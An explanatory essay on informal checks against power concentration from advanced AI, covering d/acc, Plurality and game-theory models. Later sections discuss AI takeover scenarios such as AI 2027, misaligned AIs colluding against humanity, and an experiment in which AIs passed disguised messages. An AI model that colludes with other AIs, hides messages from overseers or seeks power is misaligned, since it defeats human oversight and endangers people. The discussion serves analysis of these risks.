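# Informal checks on the concentration of power from advanced AI

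## What informal checks on power are, and why AI puts them in doubt

Informal checks on power are limits that come from what people know, say, refuse to do, or can do without. Examples include soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd, customers taking their money elsewhere, and a clerk telling a neighbour about a bribe. Formal checks, such as elections, courts, regulators and audits, rest on law or office. Societies that restrain their rulers generally use both, and formal checks can depend on informal ones, as when a court needs witnesses who dare to testify.

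The subject has drawn attention because advanced AI might weaken both at once. Researchers call that danger "power concentration", meaning that a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else.

### Power concentration and AI takeover

The fullest introduction to the problem is *Extreme power concentration* (2025), which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, wrote for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It starts from the fact that power is already very uneven, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. The profile is about a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, which no government or firm can do today.

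People disagree about how small the group must be. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post that announced the profile, Hadshar reported that some people worry mainly about one ruler or a few, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people whom nobody can hold to account. Stead and Hobbs set a stricter test in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even against resistance. They call concentration extreme when AI helps an actor acquire such power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows rich on AI but still obeys courts and can still lose its customers meets only the first condition.

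AI takeover, in which AI systems take power for themselves, differs from power concentration, which does not require AI to disobey anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can alter relations of power among people while behaving exactly as its operators intend. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, in which takeovers and coups both begin with humanity building superhuman AI and end with that AI seizing power. They differ in that the AI in a takeover has goals of its own, while in a coup a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group.

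Hadshar said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that she draws this line for analytical simplicity, and many cases would blur it. For example, a president who relies on AI advisers for every briefing may hold power in name while AI systems make most of the decisions. The line still has some practical importance for informal checks, because a human group has staff, suppliers and allies who can find out what it is doing, talk about it and refuse to help, at least until the group has replaced them.

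### How the checks depend on one another

Hadshar's notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025) sort the existing restraints into three groups. She wrote the notes after exchanges with Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British research funding agency, and warned that Ammann would probably put things differently. According to Hadshar, Ammann thinks the undermining of inherited checks and balances is the most important general cause of the risk.

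The formal checks on power are the law and elections. A second group of checks exists because capital, weapons and the ability to earn a living are spread among many people, who can then push back against a powerful actor. Hadshar calls the remaining checks soft, and her examples are access to information and the tendency of truth to convince people more often than lies do. Informal checks draw on both the soft group and the spread of resources. A leaked memo works by giving people information, while a strike works because workers can withhold their labor.

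Losing one check makes the others much easier to lose. An imaginary town has two large employers, an elected council that pays a waste inspector, and a weekly newspaper. One employer, a tannery, starts dumping chemicals into the river at night. A worker tells the newspaper, the council sends the inspector, and a court fines the tannery. If the tannery's owner had bought the newspaper and dropped the story, the law against dumping and the court would still be there, but the inspector would get no tip, and voters would have no reason to punish a councillor who cut the inspector's hours. If the newspaper had stayed independent but the other large employer had closed, a worker who reported the dumping would risk losing a job at the only large employer left. If the worker kept quiet for that reason, the newspaper would have nothing to print.

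The same dependence exists in a state. Voters keep a government in line because they can remove it, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), but those in power can also constrain voters, for instance by restricting speech. Hadshar argued in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) that control of information has played a significant part in past coups and in the decay of democracies. She made this claim in a half-hour sketch of the case for epistemic interventions, so it still needs checking against the historical record.

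### What AI changes, and four proposed remedies

Large projects have always needed many people, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Rulers needed soldiers who might refuse orders and officials who might stall. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* describes these frictions as inherited, since nobody designed them. They gave ordinary people leverage, the ability to hurt a powerful actor's interests by withholding work, money, obedience or approval. If AI systems can do the work, a small group no longer has to persuade anyone that its project is acceptable. The other worry is that one developer may pull far ahead, because AI that automates AI research could speed up its own improvement. A few companies already dominate the supply of AI. *Reframing AI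 Loss of Control* cites a figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through developers' programming interfaces in 2025, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Neither development is certain. The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that a runaway lead may never appear or may fade quickly, that competition may keep capable models in many hands, and that people who hold power now will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. But automation can take away workers' leverage even if several developers stay level. Speed is a separate problem. Hadshar argued in the interview that today's checks, including social norms, evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and human levels of ability, and may not work in a world with vast AI workforces.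 Elections every four or five years could become too slow to matter, even if nobody plans it.

Several writers have therefore proposed strengthening informal checks. One is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose d/acc programme would speed up technologies that defend people and spread power. Four ideas recur in these writers' proposals.

Quick feedback means shortening the feedback lag, the time between an abuse of power and the response of the people it affects. The sooner they notice and respond, the less the abuser can gain in the meantime.

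Shared knowledge means people have the same reliable facts about what the powerful are doing. A public record of who controls the most computing power would be an example.

Secure communication lets people share information and plan without the powerful listening in or cutting them off. The usual tools are end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and receiver can read them, and mesh networks, in which devices pass messages to one another without a central provider.

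Self-reliance is a community's ability to meet its basic needs, including energy, communication and computing, without a powerful supplier's consent. It improves the community's fallback option, which is what its members can live on if they stop dealing with a powerful actor. Solar panels increase self-reliance, as do open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

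Robodebt, an Australian government system that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, shows the harm that slow feedback can do. The system treated its calculations as correct and left recipients to prove otherwise. The people it hurt knew at once, but their knowledge did not reach anyone who could stop it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system in effect filtered out complaints, so the Cabinet did not feel the policy's effects until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission. It adds that an office staffed by people would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner, though this is conjecture, as nobody ran the scheme both ways.

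### Cooperation and competition in two small games

These proposals aim to keep a society cooperative. A society is cooperative when its members, including the powerful, keep to arrangements that benefit all sides because they would not gain by breaking them. It is competitive when each side gains by exploiting the others, or exploits them first because it expects them to do the same. Two games from game theory define this difference precisely. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

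In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or cheat. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for cheating. If the second cheats, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for cheating. The first player does better by cheating in both cases, and the second can reason the same way, so both cheat and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any numbers lead to the same result if they keep this order, from best to worst: cheating a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual cheating, and cooperating with a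 cheater.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not cheat in every round. Commenting on the experiment, John Nash described a strategy that can sustain cooperation when the game has no known last round: a player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Someone who cheats against this strategy gains 2 extra points in that round, but then gets 1 point instead of 3 in each round that follows. The strategy only works if the victim notices the cheating. A cheater who goes undetected for ten rounds gains 20 extra points, which take ten rounds of retaliation to cancel.

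It also depends on the victim being able to hurt the cheater. In the table, both players can hurt each other equally, but an employer who no longer needs workers, or a ruler who no longer needs soldiers, may face people with no way to retaliate. Those people might still be able to leave. The encyclopedia describes a version of the game with a third move, refusing to play, which gives both sides a payoff between those for mutual cheating and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, a player facing a cheat gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by cheating back and 2 by walking away, so mutual cheating is no longer stable. A good fallback option works the same way, but it does not produce cooperation on its own. If both players stay away, they get 2 each, and neither can do better by returning alone, even though both would get 3 by cooperating.

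The coordination game captures a different difficulty, that of acting together. Imagine 100 officials who receive an unlawful order. If at least 40 refuse, the order fails and each refuser is better off by 2. If fewer refuse, the ruler sacks them and each loses 3. Obeying pays 0 in either case. Refusing is worth it for an official only if she puts the chance that at least 39 colleagues will join her above 60 per cent, the point at which the possible gain of 2 balances the possible loss of 3. Two outcomes are therefore stable. If everyone expects refusal, everyone refuses; if everyone expects obedience, everyone obeys, even when all 100 think the order is wrong. (Real resistance often mixes the games, because those who stay at their desks may also enjoy the benefits when the order fails.)

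The officials need more than mutual knowledge, which is what philosophers usually call it when each person knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. With common knowledge, everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know.

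A puzzle in the same entry shows why this can change what people do. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped her face. Both diners already knew this much about the sauce. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face, concluded that she herself was messy, and wiped her face. So at the second ring both wipe their faces, which neither would have had reason to do without the announcement.

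Officials need only a sufficiently confident expectation about their colleagues, not an infinite chain of knowledge. The encyclopedia notes that theorists have worked out weaker forms of common belief for situations where the strict form seems out of reach. The requirement still affects the choice of communication tools. An encrypted message lets two officials confide safely, but after fifty such private conversations, each pair may still not know about the other forty-nine. A public statement with 60 signatures reaches everyone at once but exposes the signers.

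Those who seize power can exploit the same uncertainty. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, cited by 80,000 Hours, argues that coups are coordination games, which plotters can win by preventing everyone else from organising against them. Other military units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup has popular support, or cannot tell what is happening until it is too late. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

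## The proposals and the arguments made for them

The four ideas come from overlapping programmes. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for technologies that let people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. This covers self-reliance and much of secure communication. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues for shared knowledge and quick feedback in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. Tang developed the programme, Plurality, with the economist Glen Weyl. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, describes a way for many people, institutions and AI systems to hold one another in check.

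Hadshar's notes on checks and balances help to connect these proposals. She separates relations between equals, such as two neighbours or two states, from relations between levels, such as a government and its citizens. Equals need rules and a way of enforcing them, whether through a police force or a village that shuns a man who beats his wife. Different levels need good information about each other and something that keeps the stronger side well disposed, possibly hard leverage that each side has over the other. In this scheme, feedback, shared knowledge and secure communication supply the information, while self-reliance protects the leverage. Hadshar expects norms to matter less in the AI era. Her candidates for future checks include rules that AI systems verifiably follow, and giving people capital or computing power.

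### Why small leads grow

Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) explains how economies of scale can concentrate power without anyone breaking a rule. A company with twice the resources of a rival can make slightly more than twice the progress, so the next year it may have 2.02 times the rival's resources. If nothing interferes, the gap keeps widening until the leader controls almost everything.

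At that pace the process is slow. Suppose the rival grows from 100 to 110 in a year while the leader grows from 200 to 222.2. The ratio between them rises by 1 per cent a year, so it would take about 70 years to go from 2 to 4, and other events could change the leading company's position in that time. But AI could speed up the process. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. His worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because the discoverer could use it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else did.

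In the past, two things held leading actors back. The first was the inefficiency of large organisations, where instructions pass through many layers and departments pursue their own interests. The second was diffusion, the spread of ideas, skills and control from the leading actor to others, as when an engineer takes her know-how to a new employer or a competitor buys a product and takes it apart.

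Weak diffusion is enough to keep the ratio steady when the leader's growth advantage is small. In the example above, the gap at the end of the year is 112.2. If the rival copies just 1 per cent of it, the rival ends the year at 111.1 and the ratio returns to 2. If AI instead lets the leader grow by 50 per cent while the rival still grows by 10 per cent, the leader has 300 and the rival has 110. The rival must then copy 40 of the 190 gap, or 21 per cent, to keep the ratio at 2.

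Buterin thinks both brakes are weakening. Automation removes some of the inefficiency of size, because a firm that runs on software has fewer people to coordinate. Closed products weaken diffusion, because customers can use them without being able to inspect, alter or copy them. A factory that bought a machine could open it up, but a business that rents an AI model over the internet learns little about how to make one.

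He therefore calls for more diffusion, and for tools that connect to existing platforms without the owners' permission. For example, a browser extension that reorders a social media feed to the user's taste would take some control away from the platform while the user keeps the same friends and posts. Nobody needs a new law to write such a tool. However, the platform may sue or change its software to block the tool, and a legislature can protect or ban it.

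Other ways of spreading control need a law. The European Union requires phone makers to use one type of charging port, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to lock in its customers. Tang wants a similar rule against lock-in for social media, and cites Utah's Digital Choice Act, which took effect in July 2026. The act gives people the right to take their network of contacts to another service, much as they can keep a phone number when they change provider.

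It is doubtful whether diffusion can keep up with AI in particular. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computers were getting smaller and more widespread in the 1970s, the time of the Californian "hardware hackers". It says that AI models, by contrast, are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, because they improve with more data, computing power and electricity. The essay adds that closed models face increasing restrictions and that the United States is falling behind on open-weight AI.

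Buterin's partial answer is that he expects a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If he is right, followers will always get the capabilities the leader once had. A five-year delay is tolerable if the leader gains 1 per cent a year on everyone else, but very long if the leader gains a third each year.

### Defence and free societies

D/acc stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones. Supporters of d/acc also prefer technologies that ordinary people can own and understand.

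Buterin connects the two preferences through the claim that decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, everyone has reason to fear everyone else. He expects a period of general conflict, which ends when the strongest party takes charge or when somebody poses as a protector and never leaves. A small community can refuse a demand and survive if defence is easy. This matters for the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players may decline to play, where walking away had a payoff of 2 because nobody could punish it. If a powerful player can attack those who leave and cut their payoff to 0, they do better to stay and cheat back for a payoff of 1.

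His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of the lowland states. He contrasts both with the castles of medieval Europe. Castles were good defences too, but lords owned them, so the peasants outside got protection only on the lords' terms. The examples make the claim plausible but don't test it, since mountains may favour freedom for reasons other than defence. Castles show that easy defence is not enough if only a few people have it.

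The programme covers four kinds of defence:

- Physical defence includes anything that helps a community withstand attack or disruption. Solar panels and batteries count because a town that has them can keep its lights on when someone cuts the grid.
- Biological defence includes air filters, quick tests and vaccines that any modern medical facility can make from open instructions.
- Cyber defence includes encryption, software that confines a faulty program so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.
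- Information defence helps people to judge what is true. Buterin's examples include prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users add corrections to posts.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) gives numbers for biological defence. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He puts the total at 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one measles case infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A factor of 18 would reduce that to one or fewer, so the outbreak would fade, but a factor of 10 would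 leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. The claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range, unless people are also vaccinated. Filters and tests appeal to him because they work passively and don't need an authority to tell people what to do.

Buterin argues for combining decentralisation, defence and technological progress by considering what would happen without each. With decentralisation but no defence, attackers have the advantage, and he expects either catastrophe or the rise of a self-appointed protector. Defence without decentralisation relies on a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If everyone agreed to slow technology down, he argues, anyone who secretly broke the agreement would get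 ahead, though he grants that such restraint has so far worked against the spread of nuclear weapons.

One practical weakness is funding, because a programme that tries to avoid central points of control gives up many of the usual ways of making a profit, such as charging for access to a closed product. Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most of the relevant fields, including vaccines and hardware, are proprietary. He hopes to pay for open alternatives through new funding schemes, including one in which jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of projects that no jury has time to read about. A later discussion, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), adds the term "sanctuary technology" for systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

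### Plurality and *Gaming the Future*

Plurality aims to help people act together, whereas defensive tools help them stay independent of a powerful actor. Tang describes plurality as cooperation across differences and traces many political conflicts to a lack of common knowledge. In Tang's account of Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage, one side was arguing about the rights of individuals and the other about kinship between families. Once that was common knowledge, legislators could let couples marry without making their families kin. Tang served in the government at the time, and other factors may have contributed to the settlement.

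Plurality describes quick feedback as a loop in which people notice a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone acts, and the people affected judge the result, which helps everyone see what to notice next. Tang wants AI to support such loops locally, with each community having its own system, a "Kami", named for the Shinto spirits that each care for one river or forest. Engineers would have to build in limits, such as a cap on resources, an expiry date and a fresh democratic vote before the system takes on anything new. Without these limits, Tang expects "imperial creep", in which a system grows beyond its original task. Because people belong to many communities, no single Kami would have power over every part of someone's life.

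Plurality is only partly an informal check. Tang told an audience at Google DeepMind that "demos alone do not bend the curve" and that law and market design must follow.

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* raises objections that apply to community-run AI in general. It is often unclear who belongs to the community. Those who turn up to meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals, so an articulate minority can take over. Someone must also pay for the computing power that small, locally owned models need, enforce standards and settle disputes over data. The institute doubts that communities can arrange all this by voluntary agreement.

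Tang addresses the problem of attendance with the example of Taiwan's national assembly on fraudulent advertisements. Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages and brought together 447 citizens who were representative of the population. But the state organised and paid for the assembly, which supports the institute's point about resources.

The Cosmos Institute would rely on existing bodies that each control a small area. A malpractice insurer can charge doctors more for using an unsafe AI tool, and a hospital's purchasing officer can refuse to buy it. An AI company would then have to satisfy many separate bodies, with no new regulator. These are informal checks in the sense used here because they work by withholding money. (A medical licensing board, another of the institute's examples, usually has legal powers and is closer to a formal check.) The institute concedes that a handful of companies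 would still make the most powerful models, however many such bodies there were.

*Gaming the Future* goes further by treating AI systems as additional members of society. The Foresight Institute observes that vast numbers of people and organisations with different goals already coordinate, mostly through voluntary exchange. Each is small compared with the rest combined, so each benefits from rules that let it use the others' work. The book proposes bringing AI systems into that arrangement rather than building a single AI with the right values and letting it rule. Its model is the United States Constitution, which gives officials no more power than their jobs require and sets institutions against one another.

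The prospect of an all-powerful AI would also be dangerous before one existed. A government that believed a rival was about to gain control of the world would have reason to strike first, and might do so even if it was mistaken. The institute therefore wants to keep a takeover from looking plausible.

The proposals also include privacy technology such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. A hospital could help train an AI model while keeping its patients' records secret, and no company would need to collect everyone's data in one place. The institute admits that such methods are currently too expensive to use on a large scale.

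The institute acknowledges that voluntary cooperation can break down once one actor is almost as large as the rest of the world combined, because that actor no longer needs the others' goodwill. *Gaming the Future* therefore assumes that the balance Buterin fears losing will hold, and its checks fail if diffusion does.

### If AI arrives before the defences

Buterin has said the most compelling criticism of his programme is that there may be too little time to carry it out. Half a century would be enough to build all these defences, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, critics argue, encouraging good technology is not enough, and someone has to slow down the dangerous kind.

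The fullest debate on this point concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a single AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

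He named three conditions for this to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. That AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. Nor can it control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To meet the last condition, he would give people an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a super-persuader would then have a slightly weaker analyst on her side. If universal adoption takes too long, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

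In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that nobody in the scenario ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The scenario has no trustworthy second-best AI to do the analysing, because the leading companies have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business. He also argued that a power grid that resists hacking would not be enough for France if the other side had a robot army built with the industry of both the United States and China. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck when he had to explain who builds the defensive tools and when.

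They also disagreed about how much a short lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson answered that rolling out physical infrastructure would take an attacker years too, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example is a fair reason not to assume that defences will come first, though few people had prepared for that harm.

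Kokotajlo and Buterin both reject the idea that building one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only way forward, and both think more time would help the defence. Kokotajlo also accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. They disagree about whether any trustworthy actor will still be close behind the leader when it matters. Buterin's case depends on there being such an actor. He writes in his essay that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

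Buterin proposes two formal checks as a fallback in case time is short. One is liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue its users, the firms that offer it or its developers. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone with a computer worth attacking has a reason to secure it.

Buterin's other proposal is a way to pause AI through hardware. Industrial AI chips would carry a component that stops them unless they receive three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would cover all the chips, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and leave their own running. The pause is meant to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer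 now will later run on cheaper machines.

Each of his proposals needs different people to cooperate:

| Proposal | Who has to act | Does it need law? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that connect to platforms without permission | Programmers and users | No new law, but existing law can obstruct it |
| A personal AI on the user's own device | Developers and users | No |
| Open vaccines, air filters and secure software | Researchers, firms and donors | No |
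| Publicly available AI | Governments or other funders | No, unless public money pays for it |
| Transparency rules for AI companies | Legislatures | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Legislatures and courts | Yes |
| A hardware treaty with a pause | Governments | Yes |

Most of the proposals that need no law take years to spread, while those that could work quickly need governments, which may exempt themselves. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster and expects them to push for exemptions from any treaty. For the chips, he proposes a technical pause that works on every device at once, because it leaves less room for favours than a legal order to shut down.

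### Large groups and cheap attacks

If a large group can build anything a small group can, and more, then favouring technology for small groups cannot put them ahead. Much technology that looks decentralised also depends on centralised production. A household can run a solar panel, but making one takes mines, refineries and specialised factories. Open-weight models have the same weakness, since anyone can run them but only organisations with large data centres can train the best ones.

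The proposals survive this objection if self-reliance only has to give people a fallback good enough that they can bear to leave the powerful actor, even if it is worse than what that actor offers. A rooftop solar panel keeps producing electricity for years after its maker stops selling to the village, and a downloaded model still runs after its developer stops releasing new ones. This gives the village time to find another supplier, but not permanent independence, because panels wear out and an old model may be unable to defend against the latest attack.

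A harder objection is that attack may be easier than defence. Destroying something usually takes less effort than keeping it in order, and countries have often relied on the threat of retaliation because they could not physically stop a strike. If a small advantage in intelligence turns into a large advantage in weapons, defence may fail at some point during AI's rise even if it held before.

Buterin answers that defenders do not need to win outright, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail may be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He also thinks computer security will eventually favour the defender, because a company with access to a superhuman bug-finder will run it on its own software and fix the bugs before release, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to such a tool will find many bugs in the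 short term, and that he is more optimistic than most experts.

Both answers work only if the defender gets good tools early. Deterrence also depends on the attacker having something to lose, so it works better against an established ruler than a desperate one.

Buterin's d/acc does not oblige anyone to choose defensive technology. A company that can earn more from a surveillance product may build that instead, and the approval of his followers is a weak reason not to. He therefore returns to liability and public funding, which change which technologies are profitable.

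### Dangerous technology in many hands

Unlike d/acc, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports stronger central control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that finds it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, he argues, civilisation would probably not survive without far stronger policing and global government than it has today.

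Spreading power could then be dangerous because each additional actor adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each actor who holds a deadly technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 1 per cent with 10 such actors and about 63 per cent with 1,000.

Bostrom's thought experiment includes a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin cites it as an example of where centralised safety can lead. He would rather reduce the damage each actor can do. In the arithmetic above, if better defences cut each actor's chance of success to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk from 1,000 actors falls to about 10 per cent. That is much lower but still far too high, so defences would have to be very good to be enough on their own.

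Buterin describes the choice as giving the sheep armour or hunting down the wolves. A world government that watches everyone could find the wolves, but he warns that a powerful AI might take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replies that hunting the wolves is sometimes the only option. He gives the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

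Kokotajlo's reply seems right for some technologies, and Buterin partly concedes the point by supporting limits on the most advanced hardware. Buterin also says that making frontier AI more capable is not good just because the result is open source. However, AI models do not divide neatly into defensive and offensive tools. A model that finds software flaws helps both programmers trying to fix them and attackers trying to exploit them.

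Strict enforcement has its own dangers, because people could no longer soften a bad law by ignoring it. Hadshar notes that perfect enforcement becomes attractive when a single violation could be extremely harmful, but that it also requires much better rules and a much better way to change them.

### Whether AI systems would side with one another

A balance between several powerful AIs might not protect humans, because the AIs could cooperate against them. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences (ones whose goals conflict with people's) would have reason to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Abram Demski added that even thousands of AI companies might not provide real variety, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

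The Foresight Institute recognises part of the danger. People can never be sure that a partner will keep a promise, because they cannot look into one another's minds, but AI systems with open code could inspect each other and prove how they will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such programs could both cooperate for 3 points each, because each could check what the other would do. AIs may also be able to talk in secret. The institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI disguised inside information about Microsoft as a remark about clouds on the horizon, and another AI understood the message.

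Davidson asked why the AIs would ally with one another rather than with some group of humans. One faction of AIs could report the others in exchange for a reward. Humans could back their promises with courts they already have reason to uphold, while AIs plotting to break the law would have to trust their fellow plotters. Davidson thought the reward might not need to be large if the AI gained little from each extra share of resources.

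Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and thought the AIs might arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Once the AIs passed a certain level of ability, people might also be unable to tell which AI was lying about the others. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, because any tool it gave them for checking its conduct might be a trick. Davidson's deals look workable while humans can still test the AIs, but much less so once humans can no longer understand them.

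Developers could make such alliances harder by giving AIs narrow tasks, separate information and critics with different training. Tang's limits on local AIs would help for the same reason. All of these measures have drawbacks, and a company racing to stay ahead has little reason to accept them.

When AIs obey their owners, rival systems check each other only while their owners remain rivals, so the danger is that the owners join forces rather than that the AIs collude. Kokotajlo imagines the leading American companies merging during the AI race, which would leave one set of owners in place of several. Staff, customers and officials who learned of the merger beforehand could still object.

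## Formal models of feedback, joint resistance and self-reliance

Buterin, Tang and the others mostly argue for the direction of effects, saying that faster feedback should deter abuse and that a better fallback option should strengthen the weaker side. Simple models show how large these effects could be and when they vanish. The people in the models are calmer and better informed than real people, so the numbers below are only illustrations. The conditions under which a remedy stops working altogether are more informative.

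### How late a response can be

The repeated prisoner's dilemma offers a way to calculate how long a feedback lag a society can tolerate. Economists label its four payoffs T for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual cheating and S for cooperating with a cheater. These are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the game described earlier, which the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* also uses.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to points in the next round compared with points now. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. A low δ can mean that the player is impatient or believes the relationship may soon end.

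Suppose a ruler and a community cooperate until the ruler starts to cheat. The community notices after L rounds and cheats back in every round from then on. The ruler gets T for L rounds and P in all later ones, while honesty would have brought R every time. In total, honesty is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) while it goes unnoticed, plus δ^L × P/(1 − δ) afterwards. The ruler has no reason to cheat if honesty is worth at least as much, which simplifies to:

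δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a lag of six rounds and 0.48 for seven. Cooperation therefore holds with a lag of up to six rounds and fails at seven. Honesty is worth 30 points to the ruler. Cheating is worth 14 if the community notices after one round, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven.

The tolerable lag depends heavily on the ruler's patience. It is three rounds if δ is 0.8 and 68 rounds if δ is 0.99. If a round lasts a month, a ruler with a δ of 0.9 would be deterred by a newspaper that exposes abuses within half a year, but not by an election every four years. The election would be enough on its own only if the ruler's monthly δ were at least about 0.986.

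In this model, AI's greater speed does not by itself shorten the tolerable lag in calendar time. If rounds shrink from a month to a day, a six-month lag covers about thirty times as many rounds, but the ruler also discounts each round much less, and the two effects cancel. The tolerable lag does depend on how much more a cheating ruler can take than an honest one before anyone responds. If T rises from 5 to 10 while the other payoffs stay the same, the tolerable lag falls from six rounds to two. If T is above 21, even a response in the next round comes too late.

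### One alert observer, and the problem of false alarms

Cooperation can hold even if some players learn of cheating late. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each gets 3 per round if all cooperate. A lone cheater gets 4, but only 2 once one of the others cheats back, and 1 once both do. If everyone sees all moves immediately, cooperation holds when the discount factor δ, which measures the players' patience, is at least one third. When two of the players see each other's moves one round late and the third still sees everything immediately, the minimum δ rises only to 0.414.

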